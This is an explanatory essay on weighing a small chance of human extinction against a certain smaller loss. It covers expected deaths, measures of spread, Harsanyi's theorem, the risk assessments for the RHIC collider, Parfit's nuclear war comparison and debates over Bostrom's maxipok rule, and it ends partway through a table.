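# Weighing a Small Chance of Destroying the World Against a Certain Smaller Loss

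## A small chance of losing everyone and a certain loss of some

Some choices are between a certain harm and a small chance of a far larger one. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between removing a hazard that kills some people every year and removing one that will probably never kill anybody but could kill most of the population. The usual way to compare them is to multiply each possible death toll by its probability and add up the results. By this method, a small chance that everyone dies can equal the certain death of a few thousand people, even though the gamble ends either with no deaths or with everyone dead. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have studied such comparisons and disagree about them.

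### Three problems with the same average

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that special precautions against the worst case make sense where an outcome could be catastrophic. In 2007 he posed three stylized environmental problems, which the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote near the start of their study of how societies judge such risks:

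- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, and otherwise no deaths;
- an even chance that 400 people will die, and otherwise no deaths;
- the certain death of 200 people.

A government can remove each problem at some cost, and Sunstein's concern is which of them deserves priority.

All three problems have 200 *expected deaths*, which is the sum of the possible death tolls, each multiplied by its probability. One millionth of 200 million is 200, half of 400 is 200, and the last problem kills 200 people whatever happens. Expected deaths are a special case of *expected value*, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

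The word "expected" can mislead here, because nobody should expect 200 deaths from the problem with 200 million lives at stake. A "branch" is one way things may turn out after a choice. The coin-flip problem has two branches, one with 400 deaths and one with none. Only the problem with certain deaths has a branch with 200 deaths, and it has no other branch.

Equal expected deaths do not guarantee equal expected value either, because expected value depends on how bad each death toll is. Sunstein would give priority to the threat to 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, because he thinks losing them would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Someone who agrees with him can accept the multiplication above and still find the three problems unequal. They would be equal if 200 million deaths were exactly a million times as bad as 200.

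### The same choice for the whole world

The example extends easily to all of humanity. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) contains a projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026. Consider three options for a world of that size:

- **A.** There is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. Otherwise nobody does.
- **B.** Exactly 8,200 people die, and a fair lottery over the whole population picks them.
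- **C.** Each person runs a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, independent of everyone else's.

All three have 8,200 expected deaths. They also give each person the same one-in-a-million chance of dying, so a person who cares only about surviving has no reason to prefer one over another. In A, this is the chance that everyone dies. In B, the lottery picks 8,200 names out of 8.2 billion. In C, each person's chance is one in a million by construction.

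B uses a lottery so that everyone faces the same risk and the options differ only in how the deaths fall across the branches. If everyone knew the names in advance, 8,200 people would face certain death and the rest would face no risk. A preference between A and B might then come from a concern about fairness to those 8,200, and it would be hard to tell how much of it depended on the number of people who die together.

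The two options differ enormously in their possible outcomes. Option A has two branches, one with no deaths and one with 8.2 billion. If a million separate worlds each took option A, on average one would perish, which works out to 8,200 deaths per world. But no single world taking the option once would lose anything near 8,200 people. Option A is an *all-or-nothing risk*, meaning that its only outcomes are no loss and total loss.

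### Shared and independent risk

Options A and C give each person the same chance of death but differ in whether the deaths are correlated. If one person dies in A, everyone does, whereas in C one person's death gives no information about whether anyone else has died.

Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the effect on a small scale with the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. Suppose any flight has a 1% chance of a fatal crash. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die and a 99% chance that neither does. If they take separate planes, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies rises to 1.98%, and the chance that both survive drops slightly, to 98.01%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but flying separately makes the loss of both leaders much less likely and the loss of at least one more likely.

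When many independent risks add up, high and low results largely cancel and the total lands close to its average. With 8.2 billion people, the death toll in C will fall between about 8,020 and 8,380 in about 95% of cases. Everybody could survive, but the odds against it are a number with more than 3,500 digits. The odds against everybody dying have about 49 billion digits. The outcome of C is therefore much like that of B, with a little uncertainty about the exact toll, even though each person faces the same risk as in A.

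### Measuring the spread

*Spread* is how far the possible outcomes lie from their average. The most familiar measure of it is *variance*. To find it, one squares each outcome's distance from the average, multiplies each square by that outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, which has the advantage of being in the original units, here deaths.

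In Sunstein's coin-flip problem, each outcome is 200 deaths away from the average of 200, so the variance is 40,000 and the standard deviation is 200. The standard deviation is zero for the 200 certain deaths and about 200,000 for the one-in-a-million threat.

If N people each face a probability p of dying, the standard deviation of the number of deaths is N√(p(1 − p)) if they all live or die together, and √(Np(1 − p)) if their risks are independent. The first is √N times the second, which is about 90,600 times for the present world population.

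| Option | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone or no one | 8,200 | about 8.2 million | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| B: 8,200 by lottery | 8,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: separate risks | 8,200 | about 91 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Nearly all of the variance in A comes from the branch in which everyone dies. That branch is almost 8.2 billion deaths from the average, and the square of that distance is so large that it dominates the variance even when multiplied by the branch's probability of one in a million.

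Variance reduces a set of possible outcomes to one number and loses some information. Economists therefore often use a stricter test. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) asked when one uncertain quantity is "more variable" than another, and identified at least four plausible answers that seem to differ. One is that the more variable quantity equals the other plus noise that averages zero, whatever value it is added to.

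Sunstein's problems can illustrate this. If a coin toss adds 200 deaths to a certain 200 on heads and removes 200 on tails, the result is an even chance of 400 deaths or none, which still averages 200. A second gamble can then replace the 400 deaths with a 1-in-500,000 chance of 200 million deaths and otherwise none, which also averages 400. Since this second gamble happens only half the time, the overall chance of 200 million deaths is one in a million. Each of the two steps from the certain loss to the catastrophic threat is a *mean-preserving spread*, a change that moves probability towards the extremes and leaves the average the same.

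The same procedure turns B into C and C into A. The first step replaces B's fixed toll with C's slightly uncertain one. The second replaces each possible toll in C with a gamble between losing nobody and losing everybody, with the same average. For instance, a toll of 8,200 becomes a one-in-a-million chance of losing all 8.2 billion people. No option with 8,200 expected deaths in this population could have more spread than A, because all of A's probability is already at the two ends.

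Rheinberger and Treich build their definition of catastrophe on this idea. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of it, and they define *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for the less spread of the two. This is equivalent to holding that each further death adds at least as much badness as the one before, so that the less spread option is never rated worse. Suppose that someone rates the badness of a death toll by its square. The average score is then 40,000 for the 200 certain deaths, 80,000 for the coin flip, and 40 billion for the one-in-a-million threat. If each further death instead adds less badness than the one before, the order reverses. Most of the survey studies that Rheinberger and Treich review found that subjects leaned towards the more spread option.

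A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but one option can have a higher variance than another without being a mean-preserving spread of it. Compare an even chance of 400 deaths or none with a 90% chance of 100 deaths and a 10% chance of 1,100. Both average 200 deaths, but the standard deviations are 200 and 300, so the second option is riskier by variance. Yet its better outcome is also less extreme, since at least 100 people die, whereas the first option may kill nobody. Neither option is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the other. Two people who both dislike spread could reasonably disagree about which is worse, depending on how steeply they think badness rises with the death toll. Variance ranks every pair of options, including pairs like this one that the mean-preserving spread test cannot rank.

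### Why less variance is not the same as better

Comparing options by their variance can also go wrong in a simpler way, when their averages differ. If one option kills 200 people for certain and another has an even chance of killing 200 or none, the first has no variance and the second has a standard deviation of 100 deaths. The gamble is still plainly better, because at worst it kills as many people as the certain loss, and all of its variance comes from the chance that no one dies.

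Writers on finance found decades ago that an average and a variance are sometimes not enough to decide which of two options is better. Investors commonly judge an asset by its average return and its variance, a method that Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s. The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch attacked it in 1969, and *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his point with two lottery tickets. One ticket pays 25 or loses 5, and the other pays 45 or loses 5, all with equal chances. The second ticket is better, because it pays more if it wins and loses the same amount if it doesn't. But it has both a higher average, 20 against 10, and a higher variance, 625 against 225, so an investor who compared only those figures might think the extra return just makes up for the extra variance and judge the tickets equally good. Borch concluded that mean-variance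 analysis should not be taken seriously in practice. Johnstone and Lindley think this is too strong, since the method can give coherent results if the investor restricts in advance the kinds of asset it applies to.

Some rules proposed by safety engineers have the same problem. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, includes one from the Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences. It requires the expected number of deaths per year, plus three times the standard deviation, to stay below a limit that depends on the kind of activity. The second term is meant to penalize rare accidents with many victims heavily, and it does. Option A would score about 24.6 million, against 8,200 for B and roughly 8,470 for C. But 200 certain deaths score 200, while an even chance of 200 deaths or none scores 400 (100 plus 300). If the limit were 300, the rule would allow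 the certain deaths and forbid the gamble that might spare everyone. This case supports Rheinberger and Treich's complaint that tolerability criteria of this general kind lack a good theoretical foundation.

Comparisons of spread are therefore safest between options with the same average, as A, B and C have. This is why the definition of a mean-preserving spread holds the average fixed. Whether the option with less spread is better is a question of ethics and decision theory, not statistics.

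### Five answers and the questions between them

People who count only expected deaths regard A, B and C as equally bad. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, hold that A is much worse because extinction would also prevent the lives of all later generations, as in the forum essay *a simple argument for the badness of human extinction*. Some decision theorists reach a similar conclusion by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. Others hold that nobody should ever risk everything, even at very favourable odds. Still others would ignore very small probabilities, and if one in a million is small enough, they may regard A as the best of the three.

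One point of disagreement is whether many deaths together are worse than the same number separately. Anyone who prefers less variation between possible outcomes must also say what should vary less, since the number of deaths is only one candidate. Some ask whether it would matter if all the possible outcomes really happened, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies for quantum events. A practical question is what to do when the cautious option also leads to deaths.

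## The case for comparing expected deaths

The simplest way to compare a small chance of losing everyone with a certain smaller loss is to count only expected deaths. The argument for this starts from the equal worth of lives. The thousandth person to die in a disaster loses as much as the first, and it would be odd to think this death matters more or less because 999 others came before it. If every death is equally bad, then 8.2 billion deaths are a million times as bad as 8,200.

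Someone could agree that all deaths are equally bad and still dislike gambling with lives. A common defence of multiplying deaths by their probability is that it works out best over many decisions, but this does not cover a risk to everyone. A transport ministry makes thousands of separate safety decisions, and if it always chooses the option with the fewest expected deaths, it will almost certainly have fewer deaths in total than if it often chose otherwise. If a gamble kills everyone, there are no later decisions over which luck could even out, so multiplying needs an argument that holds for a single choice.

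### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one. Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted that the good of a society is the sum of the good of its members, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi derived the sum from premises that do not mention adding people up:

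- Each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. A utility is a number for how strongly the person favours an outcome, and expected utility is the expected value of that number.
- A planner who chooses for the whole society also ranks prospects by expected utility, with numbers of the planner's own.
- If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

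It follows that the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The formal statement in *Measure of Morality* (2025) includes two further conditions that fix the weights. First, the planner prefers a prospect if somebody prefers it and nobody objects, so every weight is positive. Second, the planner is impartial about who gets which utility, so the weights are equal.

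A case with two people shows why the premises have this effect. Suppose that Ann and Ben each care only about surviving. In one gamble, a coin toss kills both of them or neither. In the other, the coin decides which one of them dies. Each of them has an even chance of dying either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third premise the planner is too. But the first gamble ends in two deaths or none, and the second always ends in one. The planner can rate them equally only if one death is exactly halfway in badness between none and two, which means that the second death adds as much badness as the first. (This assumes that the planner does not mind whether Ann or Ben dies.)

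If 998 other people will die however the coin lands, the same reasoning shows that the thousandth death adds exactly as much badness as the 999th. It works for any other number too. We have therefore derived that deaths are equally bad, which was an assumption in the opening argument.

The algebra is short. Give each of N people a utility of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be their chances of death. The total expected utility is

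(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_N) = N − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N),

which is the population minus the expected deaths. Each term contains one person's own chance of dying and nothing about anybody else. Whether deaths come together depends on how people's fates are correlated, and the sum has no place for that. The total is the same for the shared risk, the lottery and the separate risks of options A, B and C.

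Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse must therefore give up one of the premises or add something to the utilities. Relaxing a premise slightly does not help much. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a rule close to a weighted sum.

Some of the theorem's conditions are demanding. Equal weights require comparing utility between people, and the theorem provides no way to do this, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains. This is a small obstacle when counting deaths, because most people accept that one person's survival counts as much as another's. A more serious obstacle is that the theorem fails unless everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes, and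 experts often disagree widely about the chance of a global disaster.

The example also assumes that people care only about their own survival, when most people also care about others. A mother might much prefer a lottery that could kill her but spare her children to an equal chance that her whole family dies with everyone else. If everybody felt this way, the principle that the planner should follow unanimous preferences would favour the lottery. The sum also includes only the N existing people, so it leaves out those who would have been born later. Harsanyi's theorem therefore strongly supports counting expected deaths when only the survival of present people is at stake, and supports it less strongly in other cases.

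### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists had to face the question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together at very high energy. A reader had written to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek brought up another hypothetical object, the "strangelet", and compared it to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his attempt to calm fears of a black hole seems to have started fears of strangelets, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

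A strangelet is a small lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract a nucleus, absorb it, become negative again and attract the next. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth had become a dense ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), concluded that evidence, theory or both firmly excluded a catastrophe. In theory, strangelets should have a positive charge, which would make them harmless, and small ones should fall apart. A collision is also so hot that a strangelet would be about as likely to form in it as an ice cube in a furnace.

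To avoid relying on theory alone, the physicists looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw a gap in this argument. A strangelet that a cosmic ray made on the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC might be slow enough to survive.

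Dar and colleagues considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, some of which would leave a slow strangelet behind. Over billions of years these strangelets would collect in the gas that forms stars and then destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, they calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet in any one RHIC collision must be below 1 in 10¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year for ten years, so the chance of disaster over its lifetime was below 2 in 100 million. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

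In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have given RHIC political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would draw the line somewhere below ten deaths.

Kent also explained why the original figure had sounded so reassuring. A risk of 2 in 100 million is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. But a person who dismisses that risk is thinking of one life, and RHIC would have imposed it on 6 billion people at once. By his reckoning, a risk to everyone is negligible only if it is far below 1.6 in 10 billion, the level at which expected deaths reach one.

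The claim about 500 million years was a mistake. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, so the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed within the period.

The Brookhaven panel had made similar statements. It calculated from the survival of the Moon that the chance of disaster was below about 2 in 10 billion, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, depending on the assumptions. Kent quotes the first version of the panel's report as finding "a comfortable margin of error" in the two weaker bounds. The report also described Dar and colleagues' bound as 100 million times lower than safety required, although a risk 100 million times that bound would make the destruction of the Earth likely within a few years.

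After Kent objected, the panel removed these reassurances. It also refined its calculations, which made each bound about ten times tighter, and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. The weakest of the three bounds was now 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths. (Until 2015, Kent's paper mistakenly gave twice that probability.) The panel maintained that the theoretical arguments alone were enough. Kent accepted this as a possible defence, but the public had heard a different one. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised report.

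Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound and the head of CERN's panel on the subject, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. He was right if he meant that RHIC was not going to kill 120 people, and Kent did not think it would. But this is a weak objection to the method, because anyone who calls a probability small enough has already weighed it against the size of the loss, and Kent's multiplication does this openly.

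### Upper bounds and estimates

A better reason to be careful with the figure of 120 is that it comes from an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. An upper bound is a level that the risk probably does not exceed, and the true risk may be far lower or zero. If a factory tests 1,000 fuses and none fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are faulty. It has no evidence that 3 in 1,000 are faulty, and all of them may be fine. The factory would have to test more fuses to get a tighter bound.

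The physicists had the same problem, because they had only a limited number of natural experiments to draw on. Kent stressed that their evidence was consistent with no risk at all, and that if current theory was correct the risk was exactly zero. So if the bound holds, the expected deaths are at most 120. He proposed judging whether a bound is reassuring by itself by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were known to be exactly that high. If not, the case for safety needs further support, such as the theoretical arguments, which he deliberately left aside.

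In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how the panel had come to find 1 in 10,000 comfortable. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore hardly evidence against a risk of that size. The Earth's survival since RHIC started up in 2000 also proves little, because even at the weakest revised bound the chance of survival was 99.999%.

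The bounds also rest on physical assumptions. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) lists several ways the bounds could fail. The panel's revised paper mentions one of them, that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing in a laboratory on Earth but decay in space long before it reached a star. In that case, the supernova record would not be evidence of safety, so a flaw in the reasoning behind a risk figure can matter more than the figure itself.

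Another difficulty is that "probability" has two meanings here, which the physicist Calogero (2001) separated in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* Whether negatively charged strangelets can exist is a fact about nature, and a probability for it expresses only our ignorance. Whether a given collision would produce one, if they can exist, is a matter of chance, like the throw of a die. A calculation of expected deaths can combine the two, but the result is only as good as the guess about nature. Calogero wanted one team of experts to assess the danger and another to do its best to prove the experiment unsafe, and he thought the existing studies had leaned towards calming the public.

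### How small is small enough?

Kent next looked for a standard in the rules for other hazards. For solid nuclear waste, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five. That gives 0.000005 expected deaths a year, or one death in 200,000 years. For an accident that would kill all 6 billion people on Earth, the same expected deaths correspond to a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Dar and colleagues' bound, at 2 in a billion a year, is about two million times higher.

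This derivation treats the rule as a limit on expected deaths, but a regulator could intend it only to ensure that no individual runs a yearly risk above one in a million, however many people run it. The rule would then permit a machine with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, which is 6,000 expected deaths a year. Few people would accept that, so a sensible policy cannot limit only individual risk. Kent's figure is best taken as a test of consistency, because a society this strict about nuclear waste needs a reason to be two million times more lenient about colliders.

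One possible reason is that colliders bring benefits. Kent agreed that a full comparison should count them, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives, and that 1 in 10¹⁵ might then be too strict. But his example of 120 certain deaths already allows for benefits, since he expected people to find those deaths unacceptable even after considering the scientific gains. Benefits also can't support the physicists' claim that the risk was negligible, because they can only show that a risk is worth taking. Kent answered the worry that such strict limits would halt all progress by saying that nobody had shown this. More theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have tightened the bounds for RHIC.

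Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a more permissive standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity, so asteroids already pose an extinction risk of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. A stricter version requires the risk to be far below that level. Dar and colleagues' bound is slightly too high to meet even the looser limit.

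Kent had the impression that many thoughtful people accepted some version of this test and that many others, just as thoughtful, found it irrational. He agreed with the second group. He pointed out that almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths on the grounds that natural deaths far outnumber them. He added that people may be able to deflect asteroids, in which case the natural risk is not fixed. His first reply is convincing because the size of an existing danger has no bearing on whether an additional, avoidable one is worth accepting.

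### Compton's three in a million

The atomic bomb seems to have posed the first threat to the whole planet that scientists seriously considered. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether one might set off runaway fusion in the air's nitrogen. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and Teller and others then confirmed it in detail.

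Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. According to Kent's account of the interview, Compton had decided to stop the work if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million, while Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015) gives one in three million.

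Kent found nothing in the surviving analysis from which the number could be derived. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had earlier written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of igniting the air. Later work supports Bethe on the physics. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter from the Livermore weapons laboratory, Batzel (1975) called such a reaction "completely impossible" after a new set of calculations. Kent still thought that Compton had probably given Buck the figure, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future.

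If so, the figure is useful as a limit on acceptable risk, though not as an estimate of the danger. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. In the middle of a world war, a leader might well have accepted 7,000 deaths to get the bomb first. Yet in the same interview Compton reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. It is hard to hold both views if expected deaths are all that matters.

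### A floor on the cost

Counting expected deaths is most useful when the probability of a disaster sounds too small to bother with. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 million, but they can tell 60,000 deaths from 120. The conversion needs only a probability and a population, and it lets us compare a risk to the world with the ordinary hazards that governments regulate.

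Counting expected deaths leaves out everything that extinction would destroy besides the people now alive. Kent mentioned other species, the record of human culture and all later generations, which he very roughly estimated at 10¹⁷ lives. He also assumed that society is risk averse and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. On these assumptions, a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Expected deaths are therefore a lower bound on the harm, so we can use them to show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough.

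Not everyone would accept even the floor. Some people tend to prefer the option with the wider range of possible death tolls, as subjects did in most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed. They would consider 120 certain deaths worse than the gamble, unless they gave enough weight to the loss of humanity's future.

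## The case that extinction is worse than its death toll

Most disasters leave survivors, who can rebuild and have children. Extinction leaves nobody to do either, so the last deaths cost more than the deaths before them. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
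- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is worse than the one above it, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was very much bigger.

Counting deaths supports the majority view. In a population of 8.2 billion, the 99% war kills about 8.1 billion people and leaves 82 million, so going from peace to that war adds 99 times as many deaths as going from that war to extinction. Parfit's answer depends on what the 82 million could do next. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* retells the comparison and adds that the survivors would probably rebuild civilization, whereas after a war that killed everyone there might never again be science, art or philosophy, and all the descendants we could have had would never be born.

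Parfit is right even if the future is fairly short, provided the survivors recover. The second step then eliminates 82 million lives plus everyone who would have been born later, a total that exceeds 8.1 billion once the later births reach about 8 billion. But recovery has to be more likely than not. If the 99% war had a 60% chance of ending civilization for good, the first step would already account for most of the expected loss of the future.

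Kent asked a similar question about killing everyone or almost everyone. He thought too few people had debated it to tell how most would answer, and he conceded that arguments from future lives will not convince anyone who sees little difference between the two.

### The break-even probability

The effect of future lives on a choice is easy to calculate. Suppose that one option kills L people for certain, and the other has a probability p of killing everyone. Let N be the number of people alive and F the number who would live later if humanity survived. If a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, the gamble has an expected cost of p(N + F) lives. It is exactly as bad as the certain loss when

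p = L / (N + F).

This is the *break-even probability*. Above it the gamble is worse, and below it the certain loss is.

Suppose the certain loss is one million people and the population is 8.2 billion. If F is zero, the break-even probability is about 1.2 in 10,000, so someone who counts only deaths should accept a risk of extinction up to that level to save the million. If F is 10¹⁶, the break-even probability falls by a factor of over a million, to about one in 10¹⁰. The expected loss from option A, the one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, rises by the same factor, from 8,200 lives to 10 billion, which is more than the whole present population.

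The figure of 10¹⁶ comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) describes his calculation, which assumes that one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and that each lives for a century. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ comes from the same calculation with ten billion people. He also ignored migration to other planets, and he thought longer lifespans would make little difference, since a 700-year life could count as seven 100-year lives. Including future lives made his suggested limit on collider risk ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10²² a year.

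Some estimates are far larger. Another of Bostrom's figures is 10⁵² future people. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that even a 0.01% chance that this figure is right gives an expected 10⁴⁸ future people.

### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

If F is around 10¹⁶, ordinary death tolls hardly matter next to a small change in the risk of extinction. Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. He proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that anyone acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. A permanent world dictatorship could be one.

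Maxipok concerns only the probability of catastrophe, so it works best if all the futures without one are about equally good. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought's article *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and a co-author, calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and rejects it.

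The article separates two ways of improving the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if we avoid one. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, it adds

P′K′ − PK = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term is the benefit of a safer future, and the second, which maxipok leaves out, is the benefit of a better one.

In the article's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would make the world permanently more authoritarian, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future without the government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, its expected value is 99, compared with 95 with the government. A follower of maxipok would still create the government.

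This is also a choice between a small chance of losing everything and a certain smaller loss, but here the certain loss falls on the future as well. A million deaths become less important by comparison as F grows, whereas a 5% loss of the future grows in proportion to F. However large the future is, losing 5% of it for certain is as bad as a 5% chance of losing all of it. A vast future is therefore a reason to accept many deaths today to avoid extinction, but not a reason to accept a permanently worse world to avoid it.

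Forethought considers three defences of the two-way division. The first is that any reasonably good civilization would eventually discover what is morally best and pursue it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. The second is that value has a ceiling, low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it. But a ceiling would not make bad futures similar in value, because there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get. The third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. If some groups used their share well and others badly, the total value could fall anywhere between worthless and ideal.

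*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) had already argued that if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compared reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and close and the crew navigates well. If the island is small, many ships will miss it even if they avoid shipwreck.

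Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the Forethought article, defended Bostrom's maxipok rule in comments. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether it guides people better than other rules. The same reader suspected that most permanent arrangements that exclude the best futures would preserve less than a tenth of those futures' value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another pointed out that rival governments can agree not to end the world much more easily than they can agree on what kind of world to build. These are good reasons to use maxipok as a general guide, but they help little when safety itself requires a known and permanent loss, as in the world government example.

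### How long a future is at stake

Even if every surviving future were good, F would depend on how long humanity lasted. Bostrom's and Kent's figures are for a future in which humanity survives for about a billion years. But humanity could escape one danger and die out from another a century later, so F should be an average over all possible futures, including short ones.

*High risk, low reward*, the full paper behind Thorstad's retelling of Parfit, builds on a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century has the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

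v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, and then a future that looks just like the one we face now, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r. The benefit of the cut is therefore

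fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r has cancelled out. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth only one century.

The same reasoning changes the break-even probability. We count the people alive today in full and assume that each later century would contain another N lives if humanity reached it. Then N + F = N[1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = N/r, and the break-even probability is rL/N. The table shows the results when the certain loss is one million people.

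| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake (N + F) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| No weight on future lives | 8.2 billion | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 20% risk every century | 41 billion | 2.4 in 100,000 |
| 1% risk every century | 820 billion | 1.2 in a million |
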